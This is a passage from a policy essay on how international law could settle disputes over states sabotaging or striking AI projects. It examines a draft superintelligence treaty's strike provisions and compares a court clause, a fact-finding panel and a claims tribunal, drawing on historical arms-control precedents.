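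The commission worked fairly well in the 1970s, and neither government had to lose in public. The Soviet Union complained that American shelters over missile silos hid them from its satellites, and the United States made the shelters smaller. The United States complained about tests of a Soviet air-defence radar, and the tests stopped. But the commission could not settle a dispute over a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, which the United States raised in 1983. Soviet officials did not admit that the radar broke the treaty until 1989, by which time Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations with Washington.

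Private talks of this kind would suit a dispute over a suspicious training run, which the other government might be able to explain, but they would be less useful to the owner of a destroyed data centre.

Public consultation has done no better when the accusation is serious. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running biological weapons laboratories and called a formal consultation under the Biological Weapons Convention. *The International Settlement of Disputes in the Biological Weapons Convention* notes that this was only the second in the convention's history. Members reached no agreement. When Russia then asked the Security Council for an investigation, only China voted with it.

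### A draft treaty that authorises strikes

The most detailed proposal for an AI treaty is Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a level some models had already passed by 2025, and monitor those above 10²². Members would keep their AI chips, except for small clusters, at declared sites that inspectors could visit.

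Article XII lets a member take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is working towards superintelligence in violation of the ban, or is about to. The member may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, although in an emergency the member need not try sanctions or the Security Council first. The member must publish its reasons and say when it will stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or topple a government. Other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action.

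Scher and colleagues argue that world leaders who understood the danger would be willing to use limited force against a rogue project, and that similar treaties leave such threats implicit. They prefer to state the conditions for force because they think clarity strengthens deterrence and lets the treaty restrain abuse. Their precedents include Stuxnet, the 1998 bombing of Iraq, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. These show that states carry out such attacks, but many governments considered the bombings illegal. Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is a less helpful precedent. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned that attack and said Iraq was entitled to redress, which Israel never paid.

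Suppose the United States destroyed a data centre in Brazil on mistaken evidence. If Brazil had joined the treaty, it could complain under Article XI, which expressly covers misuse of Protective Actions. The United States would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Brazil could then turn to the Executive Council, which must review every Protective Action.

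The Council would at first consist of the United States and China. It needs consensus for "proactive" decisions. The draft does not specify whether a review is one, but it gives no other voting rule. The aviation agency's council would require the United States to stand aside from a review of its own strike, but this Council would not, so the United States could block a finding against itself. If the Council did find a violation, it could require more monitoring, demand AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend a Protective Action against the offender. The draft does not mention compensation. If Brazil had stayed outside the treaty, it could not use the complaints procedure but could still be a target.

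*Article XI Dispute Resolution*, a web version of that article on the If Anyone Builds It site, explains that the article borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Convention encourages members to refer suitable cases to the ICJ, but the draft has no such provision. Scher and colleagues kept the number of decision-makers small so that the coalition could respond quickly and because the United States and China dominate AI. They hope the short deadlines will persuade members to wait for a ruling before striking, but accept that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

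The draft also could not make every such strike lawful. Dunworth points out that a treaty's enforcement provisions must respect the ban on the use of force, and that the UN Charter prevails over other treaties. Members might arguably consent to some actions on their own territory, but a state outside the agreement would not have consented to any.

MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage without any treaty, so each government decides for itself which project is dangerous. The draft keeps the threat but ties it to a limit that inspectors can check and judges could apply. It supplies much of the law that a court would need, but it does not establish a court.

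### Three designs for disputes over sabotage

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends learning from the World Trade Organization's binding dispute settlement. That model is discouraging for this purpose because the United States has disabled its appeals process and refuses to let the organisation rule on national security matters. The table compares three alternatives. For any of them to work, members would first have to promise not to attack or sabotage facilities that complied with the treaty. Without that promise, a victim would face the same problem Ukraine had with the Genocide Convention.

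| | Compulsory court clause, no security exception | Standing technical panel that finds facts only | Claims tribunal that awards money |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consent** | Hardest to obtain | Easier, as nobody rules on legality | Easier, as the attacker need not change its policy |
| **Speed** | Weeks for an emergency order, years for a judgment | Days or weeks, if inspectors have access | Years |
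| **Secrecy** | The rival sees the victim's evidence | Inspectors could see it without the rival | The owner can claim for hardware alone |
| **Exit** | Stops new suits unless the treaty provides otherwise | Ends inspectors' access | Leaves any money already deposited |

Drafters could copy the court clause from Article 64 of the *Convention on the Settlement of Investment Disputes*, which sends disputes to the ICJ "by the application of any party". The United States and China both belong to that convention, but accepting the clause there carried little risk for them. An AI treaty would also have to forbid reservations, or both countries would probably opt out of the clause. Omitting a security exception would take away one of an attacker's arguments, but it could still plead self-defence.

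Either government seems unlikely to agree to this soon. Their leaders' summit in Washington ended on 25 September with a trade truce extended by just two months, according to *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026). In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) thinks a safety pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and "enforceable brakes". A court that takes years to rule would work poorly as one of those brakes.

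Even after accepting the clause, a great power could ignore an emergency order, as Russia did, and veto enforcement, as the United States did. It could also leave the treaty before striking. The drafters could let victims sue a state for some years after it leaves over anything it did before leaving, much as the Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a member withdraws. That would not cover a strike after the exit, but requiring a year's notice of withdrawal would at least warn the target. Scher and colleagues would also make a departing state give up or disable its AI chips during that year, though they acknowledge that North Korea left the NPT and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

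Great powers have accepted fact-finding before. In October 1904 Russian warships in the North Sea mistook British trawlers for Japanese torpedo boats and opened fire, killing two fishermen. Britain and Russia agreed to an inquiry by five admirals, who reported about four months later that no torpedo boats had been there. Russia paid about £65,000. A panel on AI could similarly report whether someone had altered a training set, and leave the governments to negotiate the consequences.

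*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that imperfect inspection methods could be effective in combination. The technical body in Scher and colleagues' draft could become such a panel, but it would need different rules. Its challenge inspections require the approval of both the United States and China, and it must share everything it learns with both. If China had sabotaged an American model, any inspection the United States requested would give China the inspectors' findings about that model. A better rule would let the victim invite the panel alone and have the panel publish only its conclusions. The panel should also do routine work, so that a request to it is less likely to be seen as political. IAEA arbitration has gone unused for so long that Fisher and Mayhew think any request for it would be "profoundly politicised".

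The easiest way to defy a panel is to refuse it entry, as North Korea did when it rejected a special inspection in 1993. A great power may also be able to abolish one. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation that had blamed Russia's ally, the Syrian government, for a sarin attack. The following year, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted by 82 to 24 to let the treaty's own organisation identify attackers. An AI agreement should therefore establish its own panel, with no periodic renewal that one state can block.

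An attacker has to concede less before a claims tribunal, especially if the treaty requires the attacker to pay for damage whether or not the strike was justified. States have accepted such a rule for space. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million, partly under a 1972 convention that makes the launching state liable regardless of fault. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981.

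Making the attacker pay regardless of fault would also correct an unfairness in the 2025 draft, which asks a country to accept a strike without retaliating and offers it nothing in return. The objection is that rich states could then bomb data centres whenever they were willing to pay. The treaty should therefore state that payment does not make an attack lawful, and compensation should cover lost business as well as chips. An innocent country would still be better off than under the draft, and having to pay would be unlikely to deter a government that truly feared superintelligence.

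The attacker could deny involvement, and the victim would then need the panel's findings. The attacker could also lose the case and refuse to pay, as the United States did with Nicaragua. Members could guard against a refusal by depositing money in advance. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal paid American claimants from an account first funded with Iran's frozen assets. A great power could still decline to refill the account once awards had emptied it, so the first deposit would need to be large enough to rebuild a data centre.
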